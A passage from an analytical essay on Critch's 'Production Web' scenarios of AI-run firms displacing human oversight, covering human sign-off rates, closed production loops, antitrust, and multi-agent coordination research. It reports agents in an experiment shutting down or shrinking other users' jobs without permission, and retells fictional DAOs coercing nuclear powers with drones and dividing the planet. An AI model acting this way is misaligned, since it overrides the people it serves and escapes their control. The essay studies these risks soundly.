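Competition may have had little to do with the decline in checks. People stop reading approval requests because they are tedious and because the last hundred were fine, and a programmer working alone on a hobby would probably do the same. Those who used the agent 750 times may also have trusted it more from the start than those who gave up after ten. Still, the figures show that checks can decline without pressure from a rival. Critch's process would then need less competitive pressure than he supposed, at least to start.

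The same research partly supports Christiano's side. Only about 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from business customers and other developers appeared to be irreversible. Software that needed an hour per decision would run at about 84% of full speed if it stopped only before irreversible actions and waited a day for each approval, and at 99% if it waited an hour. Companies may therefore be able to keep the checks that matter most with a small fraction of the delay that keeping them all would cause. The share of irreversible actions would probably be higher in a company that builds factories than in one that mostly writes software.

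### An AI in charge of three businesses

In July 2026 a San Francisco start-up called Skyfall announced a plan that resembles the opening of story 1a. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the company would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and let its AI control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would handle only the legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, opening bank accounts and filing taxes. Skyfall aimed to double the business's revenue within six months and promised to publish its failures too.

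By November the AI, called Steve, was running three small online businesses that Skyfall had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported early results supplied by the company. One business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%. Another was still 3% below its level when purchased, and Skyfall had owned the third too briefly to judge.

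The first result beats the company's own target, but it is a percentage, so the business may still be small. One that went from 1,000 dollars a month to 2,277 would have the same increase. Revenue can also rise because a new owner spends more on advertising, in which case profit might fall. To find out what the AI contributed, Skyfall would need similar businesses with human managers and the same budget. The gap between the two businesses doesn't measure the value of dropping human checks, because the same system runs both for the same owner.

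Steve also has delays. Stanciuc recounts that during a routine website update at one of the businesses, an agent responsible for growth assigned the job to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back. The two kept passing it to each other because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed. Steve eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent, in effect a manager, to settle such disagreements. Critch's companies negotiate without friction once they have removed the people, but a company made of software can also get stuck, and the remedy may use up some of the time saved by removing people.

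Leading AI models were also poor managers in Skyfall's own tests not long before. In late 2025 the company published a business simulator in which players run an amusement park, and human players did several times better than the best AI agents. AI has improved quickly since, so the result may already be out of date. But it suggests that until recently a company would have lost money by letting software make all its decisions, however much time it saved.

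The human role at Skyfall AI seems to have grown between the plan and the launch. In July, the plan was for people to handle only legal and regulatory matters. In November, the company announced that a human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. It may have been describing the same arrangement more fully, or more cautiously. But Skyfall sells the idea of a company that runs itself, so it has more reason than almost any other firm to remove people from its decisions. It has still kept a person in charge of the most important ones, which suggests that it doesn't yet expect to lose much by waiting for that person to decide.

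## Can production carry on without human customers and owners?

People supply a company's income as customers and are entitled to its profits as shareholders. As long as either is true, somebody has a reason to keep supplying food and water, at least to people with money. The Production Web becomes deadly only when the companies can sell to one another and no longer have to spend the proceeds on anyone else.

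Critch and Russell point out that much production on Earth already happens without humans. An algal bloom takes energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. They also compare automated industry to a colony, which depends on its home country at first and can revolt once it supplies itself. These comparisons help to show that a self-sufficient industry is possible, but not how companies that people founded, own and buy from would form one.

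### What a closed loop needs

Each industry on Critch's list supplies something the others use. Mining and materials companies provide metal and cement, real estate companies provide sites, construction companies put up buildings, and utilities provide power. Precision manufacturers make the machines, including the robots that work in the mines. Critch and Russell added freight and logistics in 2023, since materials and machines have to be transported. Farms, schools and hospitals are not on the list because machines don't need them.

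Scott Alexander, whose 2016 essay introduced the "ascended economy", reduced the idea to two companies. One makes mining robots and trades them for steel. The other uses the robots to produce steel, which it trades for more robots.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot mines 3 tonnes of steel before it wears out and that a new robot takes 2 tonnes to build. A hundred robots mine 300 tonnes, enough to build 150 new ones, so the stock grows by half each cycle. After ten cycles there are about 5,800 robots, and after twenty about 330,000, with no sales to humans. The two companies can trade robots for steel without money, and any price between 2 and 3 tonnes per robot leaves both better off.

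The loop works only because a robot mines more steel than its replacement uses. If electricity, transport and spare parts use the equivalent of another 0.8 tonnes of steel per robot, the number of robots grows by only 7% a cycle. If they use a full tonne, it doesn't grow at all, and if they use any more, it eventually falls to zero. A real loop would have to produce enough of thousands of inputs at once to replace what it uses.

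A production loop that lacks just one input, unlike a closed loop, depends on whoever supplies that input. Suppose each robot needs a control chip that only a human-run factory can make, and the factory sells each chip for half a tonne of steel. The stock still grows by 20% a cycle, but the people at the chip factory can stop the business by refusing to sell, so it has to keep producing steel that they want. In Critch's stories, the precision manufacturers remove this dependence because they can build nearly anything. The ending relies on that demanding assumption.

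Even a complete production loop needs ore and land. The robots need not harm anyone while these are plentiful, but after enough cycles, mining will spread onto farmland.

### Why anyone would build one

Alexander gave the main objection himself. The first companies existed to sell things to people, the next ones to sell things to those companies, and so on, however long the chain becomes. Nobody wants a loop that makes steel for robots and robots for steel, so nobody would pay to set one up. The same reasoning applies to ownership. A company may belong to a fund that belongs to another fund, but people put up the original money, so at the end of the chain there should be human shareholders. A very rich person could finance a loop on purpose, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would. (Critch's later account of owners who accept humanity's replacement gives one possible reason.)

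Alexander's argument is a good objection to the idea that companies would deliberately build a closed loop, but they may not need to. The ordinary economy is already full of loops. Steelworks use machines made of steel, and the factories that equip power stations run on electricity. People tolerate this roundabout production because some of the steel ends up in cars and refrigerators. If companies automated every step to make cars cheaper, they would also have built everything a closed loop needs. The only remaining change would be for the surplus steel to stop going into cars. The machinery is therefore easy to explain, but Alexander's argument still makes it hard to explain why the surplus would be diverted.

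Alexander thought production without human customers and owners could arise by accident. In one real case, two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than 20 million dollars. But that loop only involved prices, and nobody had to produce anything to keep it going. He also suggested that small errors could build up over many layers of suppliers. If each of a hundred layers served the one below it 99% faithfully, the last would be only about 37% faithful to the customer at the bottom. But a supplier whose product doesn't suit its buyer tends to lose the sale, which corrects many of these errors. The errors most likely to survive are the profitable ones. Alexander mentioned a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit the time light takes to travel between the two markets, and he wasn't sure whose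 needs they would serve.

A later objection comes from a writer whose online scenario, "Autofac", is named after a Philip K. Dick story about automatic factories that people can't switch off. Critch had noted that Dick's story resembles his own Story 1d. The writer saw no good reason to automate consumption, because consumption is the purpose of production. The writer argued that when part of an economy begins to serve only itself, it collapses, and people call it a bubble.

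Bubbles burst when investors stop paying for them. Alexander's two companies have no such investors, since the steel from one cycle pays for the robots of the next. The version with the human-made chip is much more exposed, because if its owners borrow the money for chips and the lenders lose faith, the mining stops. So the bubble argument is stronger against a loop that is still growing towards self-sufficiency than against one that has reached it. The writer conceded that an economy made up entirely of such a bubble might sustain itself, but doubted that the smaller bubbles would survive long enough to merge.

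The companies in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* avoid that difficulty by having real customers in the meantime. They sell people enormous quantities of cheap goods while building up the industries they will later use for themselves, so lenders would have no particular reason to lose faith in them.

### Owners who want nothing but growth

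Critch replies to Christiano that owners with no plan except to acquire more will crowd out the rest. Such owners would also be customers, since reinvesting everything means buying things like mines and robots instead of food. If they came to hold most of the wealth, most orders would be for machines, and factories could keep running with few human buyers.

In his essay, Alexander imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematics, and supposed that such creations account for 0.1% of the preferences that drive the economy. He wasn't worried, because they would have only as much power as they had money. But suppose a fund with 0.1% of all wealth exists only to grow. If it earns 10% a year and spends nothing, while human owners earn the same and spend half their earnings, it would own half of all wealth in about 150 years. If people spent only a tenth of their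 earnings, it would take about 750 years. If wealth earned 50% a year and people spent half their earnings, it would take about 38 years.

Alexander's reassurance therefore holds for a while, and Critch's reply matters mainly if growth becomes very fast. The calculation also leaves out taxes, theft and the possibility that people notice what is happening.

It matters just as much what kind of owner the fund is. A pension fund that reinvests every dollar for forty years still holds its shares for future pensioners, who will eventually want to spend the money. Critch's reply works only if the owner isn't a person and answers to nobody. The DAOs in Story 1d come close. One of them does well on the stock market and then buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. An ordinary company with human shareholders qualifies only if its managers, human or automated, have stopped working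 for those shareholders.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) produces an extreme version of this result, in which a foreign owner of AI ends up buying a country's entire capital stock. The researchers explain that this happens because the model treats the economy as closed, so the foreign owner can't take its earnings abroad and has to buy domestic assets with them. When the model includes foreign trade, the single figure becomes a range, and the researchers call their headline result the "fully-reinvested pole", not a central estimate. They also set the pace of automation in advance. The simulation illustrates what happens if one owner reinvests everything it earns, but it provides no evidence that such an owner will exist, and a foreign owner may be human.

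### If people can't afford to buy

In the stories, people stay well supplied until late in the process. Economists have worried about an earlier problem, that laid-off workers stop buying things. The lost demand could slow automation before any closed loop formed.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate their layoff model with proportions that can be converted to dollars. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 dollars per task and AI costs 30. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods. Each automated task then saves the firm 70 dollars and reduces the industry's sales by 35 dollars, with most of that loss falling on the firm's rivals.

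The basic model assumes that the owners spend none of their profit on the industry's goods. If they spent half of the 70 dollars there, they would fully replace the lost sales. But when the lost spending exceeds the saving, as in the earlier example of a 30-dollar saving and a 50-dollar loss, the owners would not fully replace the lost sales even if they spent everything. A basic income would help people keep buying, but in this model it doesn't make firms automate less, because a firm receives the same share of the extra spending whether it automates or not.

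Falling wages slow automation. If the wage in the example dropped from 100 dollars to 40, replacing a worker would save 10 dollars instead of 70. As wages approach the cost of the AI, firms lose their reason to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Pyrrhic solution, since the workers who keep their jobs earn little more than the machines cost. They also allow for displaced workers moving to better-paid jobs, in which case layoffs raise spending and competing firms automate too little.

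The model covers one industry and a single period, so falling profits can't leave firms too poor to buy the next generation of machines. That is probably the most direct way weak demand would slow the process in Critch's stories. Firms in the model also don't sell machines to one another. Their sales come from workers and a fixed amount of outside spending, so the model leaves out the trade that keeps the Production Web going.

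Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study almost the reverse situation, asking when automation can pay for itself. Their model economy uses ordinary capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does the work of employees but which owners can accumulate like machines. Each kind of income has a fixed saving rate. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from the income earned by capital and artificial labour can cover the cost of maintaining the automated system and extending it to more tasks, without workers' savings.

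In an invented example, an economy has an output of 100 and its automation programme costs 20 a year. Capital earns 40, artificial labour 15 and workers 45. Owners save 30% of what capital and artificial labour earn, which comes to 16.5, and workers save 10% of their wages, or 4.5. The programme can go ahead, but only with the workers' savings. Later, artificial labour earns 36 and workers 24. The owners' savings are now 22.8, enough to pay for the programme without the workers, so the economy has reached breakaway. This would be true even if output had fallen to 95 with the same income shares, since the owners would still save about 21.7. Edhan and Hellman prove in general that this can happen. Automation can become easier to finance while it makes the economy less productive, because it moves income from workers to owners.

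This supports Critch in one respect, because making workers poorer may not stop a process that needs neither their savings nor rising output. But breakaway concerns who pays for investment, and the savers may all be human shareholders, so it is not a closed loop. It can also happen while people still do much of the work. If machines can do 90% of tasks, and each job consists of ten core tasks drawn independently from the full range, about 65% of jobs still need a person for at least one task. People in those jobs keep earning and buying, though nearly all of the jobs disappear as automation approaches 100%.

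Edhan and Hellman assume that markets pay each input what it contributes and that all goods are sold, so their model can't show weak demand slowing automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model can't show companies replacing human customers with one another. A model of Critch's story would have to include both the fall in household spending and the rise in orders for machines that makes up for it.

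Suppose households buy 70 of an economy's 100 units of output and companies buy the other 30 as new equipment. Layoffs then cut household purchases to 50. Total sales hold up only if companies raise their orders from 30 to 50, and whether they would depends on what the equipment is for. A bakery won't buy a second oven when its customers are poorer, but a mine that supplies robot makers might well expand if the robot makers are selling to other mines. If nearly all investment ultimately goes toward making things people buy, as Alexander believed, falling demand should stop the process long before people starve.

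If a large self-supplying sector already exists, a slump might instead close the bakeries first and leave the companies that trade with each other still running.

Trade between people and machines could also stop for reasons unrelated to layoffs. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy of human and AI agents, each acting independently. In its equilibria, two agents trade only if each can at least double its marginal utility (the benefit it gets from a little more spending) by buying from the other. In some equilibria, the more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to the weaker ones. A machine economy could therefore stop trading with people because the trade wasn't worth enough to both sides. People would be no worse off than before, unless the two economies needed the same land.

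### Who owns an economy with no human workers?

The most direct answer to Critch's ending is McAllester's (2026) *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, which assumes an economy with no people in its factories or management. McAllester defines the economy's purpose as human consumption, with each good weighted by its market price. He then applies a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that a plan is optimal (no small change would improve it) exactly when there are prices at which every active production process breaks even and no idle one could make a profit. Competing companies can therefore take the place of a central planner. Goods that consumers never buy directly, such as engines for cars, get "shadow prices" that reflect their use in production.

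Under these rules, a closed loop loses money. Suppose a mine and a robot factory occupy a field that could grow 100 dollars' worth of food. All the steel goes into robots, and all the robots go into the mine. Whatever prices they charge each other, one company's income is the other's cost, so together they earn nothing and still owe 100 dollars for the field. The optimal plan is to close both and grow food.

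But McAllester gets this result by making human purchases the goal. His model is static, with no saving or growth, and his production processes are linear. He doesn't explain where people without jobs get their money. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everybody had the same basic income, but he sets aside questions of fairness. He also leaves open whether an automated system that pursued this goal would continue to do so as the economy changed.

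The example changes if software can own money. A DAO might offer 150 dollars for the field, and the farmer might accept. The DAO would first have to earn that money by selling something that somebody valued, so it would still need people at that point. If it rented the field, it would have to keep serving human customers to pay the next year's rent, whereas one good year might be enough to buy the field outright. After a purchase, the farmer would have money to spend or invest, but everyone else would have a little less land to bid for. After enough such sales, people could hold a great deal of money and own very little that produces food. This is perhaps the likeliest way for a loop to close without fraud or violence, and it would take a very long time if people were reluctant to sell or raised their prices as land became scarce.

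People who keep their shares are in a much better position. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes an optimistic case in which households own the income from automation. AI raises productivity enough for them to save more, and output, capital and total consumption all rise. Even in this case, households with few assets live mainly on wages and government transfers, so higher total consumption wouldn't guarantee a good life for everyone.

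*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), citing Critch and Russell, considers an outcome in which a fairly stagnant human economy carries on beside a booming and increasingly self-contained AI economy. The human share of the total gradually vanishes, but inequality among people may fall after an initial rise. People could survive with a vanishing share. If the human economy stayed at 100 while the AI economy grew to a million, people would have 0.01% of the total and live as they did before. For Critch's ending to happen, the AI economy would also have to take the human economy's land and water, which would be much easier if people had already sold them or couldn't defend them.

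Legal ownership is also worth little without control. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) observes that once whole chains of production and distribution run automatically, people can hand their discretion over to the machine. An owner may then receive the profits of a business without making any of its decisions, which is comfortable only as long as the software keeps paying. In story 1a, the boards still exist at the end, and shareholders presumably still hold their shares, but the companies no longer act on either. The critics' point about misaligned AI applies just as strongly here, because an automated CEO that was aligned with its owner would pay the dividend.

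Critch accepts that human customers matter. Explaining the choice of healthcare in 2024, he said that people still have some ultimate influence over it as its end consumers, and that humanity must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive. One reader replied that machines can expand so much faster that anything specific to humans would soon be too small to count. That is a reason to expect the human share of the economy to be small, but not yet a reason to expect it to disappear.

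### What economic figures could reveal

Labour's share of income is the statistic people cite most often in this debate, but it doesn't show whether people remain the economy's customers and owners. It could fall to zero while people owned every company, collected every dividend and bought everything the companies made, or hold steady while software bought out the human shareholders. A fall does show that people depend more on owning things or on transfers, which is bad for those who own nothing. But even that conclusion needs care. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and companies' markups, not from productive machinery. The paper adds that economists still dispute whether automation should lower labour's share at all, since this depends on how easily machines can replace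 people.

Growth figures have a similar weakness. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", where measured activity grows explosively but humans have lost control. Mines and robot factories that served only each other would appear in the national accounts as an investment boom, just as spending on a new railway counts as investment before the line carries any passengers.

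Profits might be more informative. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect profits to shrink during mass layoffs if firms are automating so much that they destroy the demand they all share, whereas in standard models of competition cheaper technology raises profits. If companies were successfully selling to one another in place of human customers, profits should hold up. In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas thought that layoffs hadn't yet been large or fast enough to shrink profits in this way.

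Trade between AI agents is harder to interpret. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which agents with limited resources needed energy to keep running. Without any economic instructions, they produced things, exchanged resources and negotiated over access to opportunities. So software can act as a customer on its own behalf if it's in an environment where it needs resources to keep running. But the researchers built that environment, and simulated agents don't own physical assets such as mines.

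In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues classify agent economies partly by how separate they are from the human economy. They think current trends lead to a vast and highly "permeable" agent economy, which is nearly the opposite of a closed loop, although they expect it to bring inequality and systemic economic risk. Counting payments between agents couldn't show whether they are right, because the count would include payments from a family's agent to a shop's agent for groceries as well as payments for a robot factory's steel. To tell these apart, a statistician would have to trace whether the goods eventually reach a household and whether the profits reach a person.

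## Can firms, their AIs or governments agree to stop?

Competitive pressure lasts until the competitors agree to end it or someone forces them to. In the earlier example of ten firms deciding whether to drop human sign-off, every firm ends up at −1 if all race and at zero if all hold back, so each would gain from a pact that bound the others. Critch doubts that anyone will make such a pact in time. The companies' boards, their AI systems or governments could try, and each would face different difficulties.

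### Boards and antitrust law

Critch says boards give up their check-ins because bargaining between them failed or never began, and he adds in brackets "see: antitrust law". He doesn't elaborate, but the valley with 20 chip makers suggests what he meant. If the chip makers agreed to halve their water use, they would make fewer chips, prices would rise, and the companies might even earn more than before. A judge would see competitors agreeing to restrict their output, as the members of a cartel do, and couldn't easily tell whether they had done it to help the farms or to make more money.

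In story 1a, the consumer welfare standard protects the companies because their goods are so cheap. The same standard would count against an agreement to slow down, because customers would get less or have to wait longer, and courts that looked only at prices and output would forbid it.

Antitrust law still lets any company slow down on its own, and it lets competitors ask a legislature for a rule that binds them all. Even without antitrust law, the ten firms' pact could collapse, because each firm gains by dropping sign-off whatever the others do. But a legal pact would be easier to hold together, because its members could write down the terms, pay an inspector and sue a member that cheats, instead of having to trust each other as they would in a secret pact.

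One commenter on the 2021 post wanted more antitrust enforcement and thought that multipolar failure would most likely come through market failures, which might require new grounds for action against AI firms. The law could in principle stop large companies from shutting out rivals while still letting them agree on safety, but in practice a safety rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow also shuts out their rivals.

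### The slowdown dispute of 2026

AI developers have since tried something close to what Critch hoped boards would do. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that high-ranking employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

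Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the earlier public exchange, and that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

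Amodei had anticipated the problem. In the essay, he wrote that it would help if the American government mediated "or at least" enabled talks between the developers, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

These events support Critch in two ways. People inside the companies described the pressure much as he had, and merely suggesting a joint slowdown brought an antitrust suit within a week. The suit is only an allegation, though, and a court may well decide that replying to an essay doesn't amount to an agreement. The events also count a little against him, because the heads of four rival companies publicly said they favoured slowing down. But a company risks little by saying this, and delaying a product that a rival was about to match would be much stronger evidence against him.

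### A few developers and thousands of firms

Four developers are much easier to bring together than the companies in the 2021 stories. Suppose a contract requires each firm to keep human sign-off and takes effect only if every firm signs. In the ten-firm example, a firm that signs loses nothing if another refuses, because the contract is then void. If the other nine have signed, the last firm gets zero by signing and −1 by refusing, because refusal restarts the race. This contract solves the firms' dilemma as long as they can check on one another.

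An agreement to stop fails if even one firm refuses. The table uses an invented 1% chance that each firm refuses for some reason of its own, such as spite, confusion or an owner who doesn't care how the race ends. It also shows each firm's share of the harm if the harm falls equally on all of them.

| Number of firms | Each firm's share of the harm | Chance that all of them sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 96% |
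| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |

A contract for a thousand firms would have to tolerate some refusals, which would make refusing attractive. In the ten-firm example, a lone outsider earns 0.2 while the nine members each earn −0.8. Dasdan likewise argues that as a group grows, each member gains less from its own restraint, while the temptation to defect stays the same. He also cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can protect a shared resource if the group is small, its boundaries are clear, and members can monitor one another and punish cheats with graduated penalties. Four AI developers come closer to meeting these conditions than the world's steelmakers, builders and freight companies do.

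The developers also sell the product that everyone else is racing to adopt. If they agreed to limit what management software could do, thousands of customers might lack the software they need to race, and one agreement among suppliers would replace many among buyers. In story 1a, however, the underlying algorithm is public, so a new supplier could ignore the limits.

The developers' motives are unusual too. They may be afraid of their own technology, unlike steelmakers, and they may also like an agreement that keeps newcomers behind them. Their success in slowing down together would therefore be little evidence that ordinary companies could do the same, but if even they failed, a thousand companies with less reason to worry would probably fail too.

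### Leaving the bargaining to the AIs

A commenter on the 2021 post asked why the automated CEOs wouldn't solve the problem themselves. One or more of them could independently see where the race was heading, explain it to their boards, and propose a plan that would leave every company better off. They could then take the plan to the other companies, many of whose CEOs would also be looking for one.

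Kosoy argued more generally that if each AI does what its owner wants, people can ask the AIs to design better ways of cooperating. She added that even AIs that are bad at cooperating would have a reason to modify themselves if they saw a small chance that others would do the same. She thought the question needed more research, but found it plausible that solving alignment would also solve the problem of cooperation.

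Even a small chance that the other AI has modified itself might be enough to justify doing the same. To use invented numbers, if an AI would lose 1 unit by modifying itself, and two modified AIs would each gain 100 by cooperating, the change is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other has changed is above 1%. But a modified AI has to be able to recognise another one. If it can't, it will also cooperate with AIs that exploit it, and may lose far more than 1 unit.

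Shulman, too, thought that capable AIs aligned with their owners could do the technical work on cooperation. He expected the more important coordination problems to come earlier, among the people developing AI. Critch and Christiano agreed that an aligned AI doesn't automatically bargain successfully. Critch wanted researchers to build tools for bargaining. As a modest example of technology that changes how people cooperate, he mentioned smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement once its conditions are met.

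Economists have since given reasons to expect AI to make agreements much cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of making deals shapes companies and markets. Making a deal involves finding out prices, negotiating terms, writing the contract and checking that the other side keeps to it, and AI agents may soon do all of this for very little. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because it is limited by computing power rather than anybody's time. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, expects the cost of negotiating and enforcing agreements to collapse. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, bases a hopeful picture of society on the same idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

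Bargaining can restore sign-off among the ten firms, but it also rewards the firm that dropped it. Suppose that nine keep sign-off and one drops it. That firm gains 0.2, while the nine lose 7.2 between them. If bargaining costs nothing, the nine can pay the tenth 0.5 to restore sign-off. This costs them less than 0.06 each, and all ten are better off than if the tenth had stayed without it. But compared with before it dropped sign-off, the tenth firm is 0.5 better off and the other nine are slightly worse off. Next time, every firm will want to be the one that threatens to drop sign-off. Automated negotiators could make such threats as easily as they settle them.

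Shahidi and colleagues see other limits. When sending a message takes no effort, people send too many, as employers have found with job applications written by AI. Using an agent may also make sense for each person or company but lead to a poor result when everyone does it, particularly when deals affect people who have no part in them. The farm workers in the valley are affected in this way. An AI agent could present their case to the chip makers at almost no cost, but it would have nothing to offer in return.

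Easier bargaining also speeds up the race. Critch's companies pull ahead because they make ordinary deals so quickly, and anything that helps AIs negotiate a truce will also help them order steel. Since a truce may need a thousand signatures and a steel order needs only two, companies will probably sign many orders before they sign a truce if both kinds of agreement become easier at the same rate.

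Machines bargain successfully in some of Critch's stories. In Story 1d, a DAO gets the leaders of all the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, and lethal drones visit some of them to pressure them into agreeing. Later, three DAOs that are covering the Earth with factories avoid a conflict by dividing the planet, and the space above it, into three sectors. These systems can reach and keep agreements with one another, but the disaster still happens because no one in the negotiations represents people. If the three DAOs had been loyal to human owners, they could presumably have set aside some farmland in the same negotiation. This episode therefore fits the critics' reading, in which misalignment causes most of the harm, better than Critch's emphasis on bargaining failure.

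### Experiments with an agent for each person

Today's AI agents often coordinate badly even when each is only trying to help its user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared two ways of serving several people whose requests competed for a scarce resource but left room for useful compromises. Either one agent acted for everybody, or each person had an agent and the agents could message one another. They used up to five leading models and 77 scenarios, and normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

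In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their corrections included in a software release before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so other patients had to be moved. The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The third shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

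| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Larger groups did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. As the groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. The OpenAI and Qwen models also shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

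Letting the agents talk helped in some settings but not in others. Without messages, the groups sharing the computing budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about patients, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them.

A fourth setting, in which personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, comes closest to Critch's account of haste. One user in each group made a special request, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but that agent often ordered before reading its messages, so it had seen the request only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read everything,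 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran the cases unchanged.

That block is a small check-in that takes a little time and makes the agent listen. No one lost business by waiting here, but companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to remove it.

The failures were easy to fix, which gives the critics some support. Stricter instructions at the clinic raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's rate. Putting an extra agent in charge of the computing budget helped groups of every size. Better models may also soon stop failing to read messages. But the researchers could give every agent the same instructions, and nobody can do that for a thousand competing companies. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader won't always be available when such groups form on their own.

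Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, base a framework for the Australian government on this difficulty. They distinguish AI agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. From each group to the next, a company controls less of what might go wrong, and neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close some of the gaps. A Production Web that crossed many industries and countries would probably fall in the last group.

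The experiments test agents' ability to coordinate more than their willingness to do so. Nobody made a profit by cheating, and no user went out of business. Paliskara and colleagues mention earlier tests closer to the dilemmas economists study. GovSim examines whether AI agents use a shared resource sustainably, CoopEval examines what keeps them cooperating in social dilemmas, and DPBench examines when they block one another's access to shared resources. These tests measure points in a game, whereas *Worse Together* measures what users received. None of these experiments includes companies whose growth depends on winning.

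The arrangement that worked best without special instructions could raise antitrust concerns if competing companies used it. A single agent acting for all 20 chip makers in the valley could probably divide up the river sensibly, but an antitrust authority would want to know whether it was also dividing up the market. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people can still choose the institutions through which AI agents deal with one another. For competing companies, governments make much of that choice.

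### Shulman's argument from governments

Shulman thought a handful of governments could stop the process described in Critch's stories. In 2021, he put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of more than $130 trillion worldwide. Together, that is roughly 40% of world output, and he noted that AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

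If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would learn that unregulated havens for AI were going to kill everyone, including them. Shulman thought the leading powers were few enough to bargain and rich enough to accept a large cost while staying ahead of everyone smaller. He compared their motive to the fear of nuclear war, which is more immediate and selfish than the wish to limit climate change. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it.

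Critch asked Shulman whether he meant that America and China wouldn't race to the bottom in giving up control of their technology, and how confident he was. Critch himself put the chance of a fatal race of this kind at 10% or more. He added that his estimate had fallen considerably over about three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies. Shulman gave no number, but replied that the two countries might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though they probably wouldn't.

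The two men held fairly similar views on the danger from governments, since a 10% risk is compatible with "probably wouldn't". Shulman claimed more firmly that competing corporate boards couldn't cause the disaster unless alignment had failed badly for both companies and governments.

Another commenter thought Critch's slower stories require people to keep failing to coordinate while they can still shut the systems down. The closest precedents the commenter could find were the response to Covid, the years before the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis, though none was exact. The commenter also took the many nuclear near misses as a sign that something pushes countries away from the worst outcomes. That may be right, but luck could also explain why those near misses went no further.

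Dasdan thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, inspectors can't easily verify what a developer is doing, and newcomers can enter cheaply. He also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. But Russia and Ukraine were trying to defeat each other, whereas the governments Shulman describes would face a common danger. Inspectors would also find it much easier to spot factories spreading over farmland than to determine what a model can do, though by then the companies might be too strong to stop.

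### Countries that compete for companies

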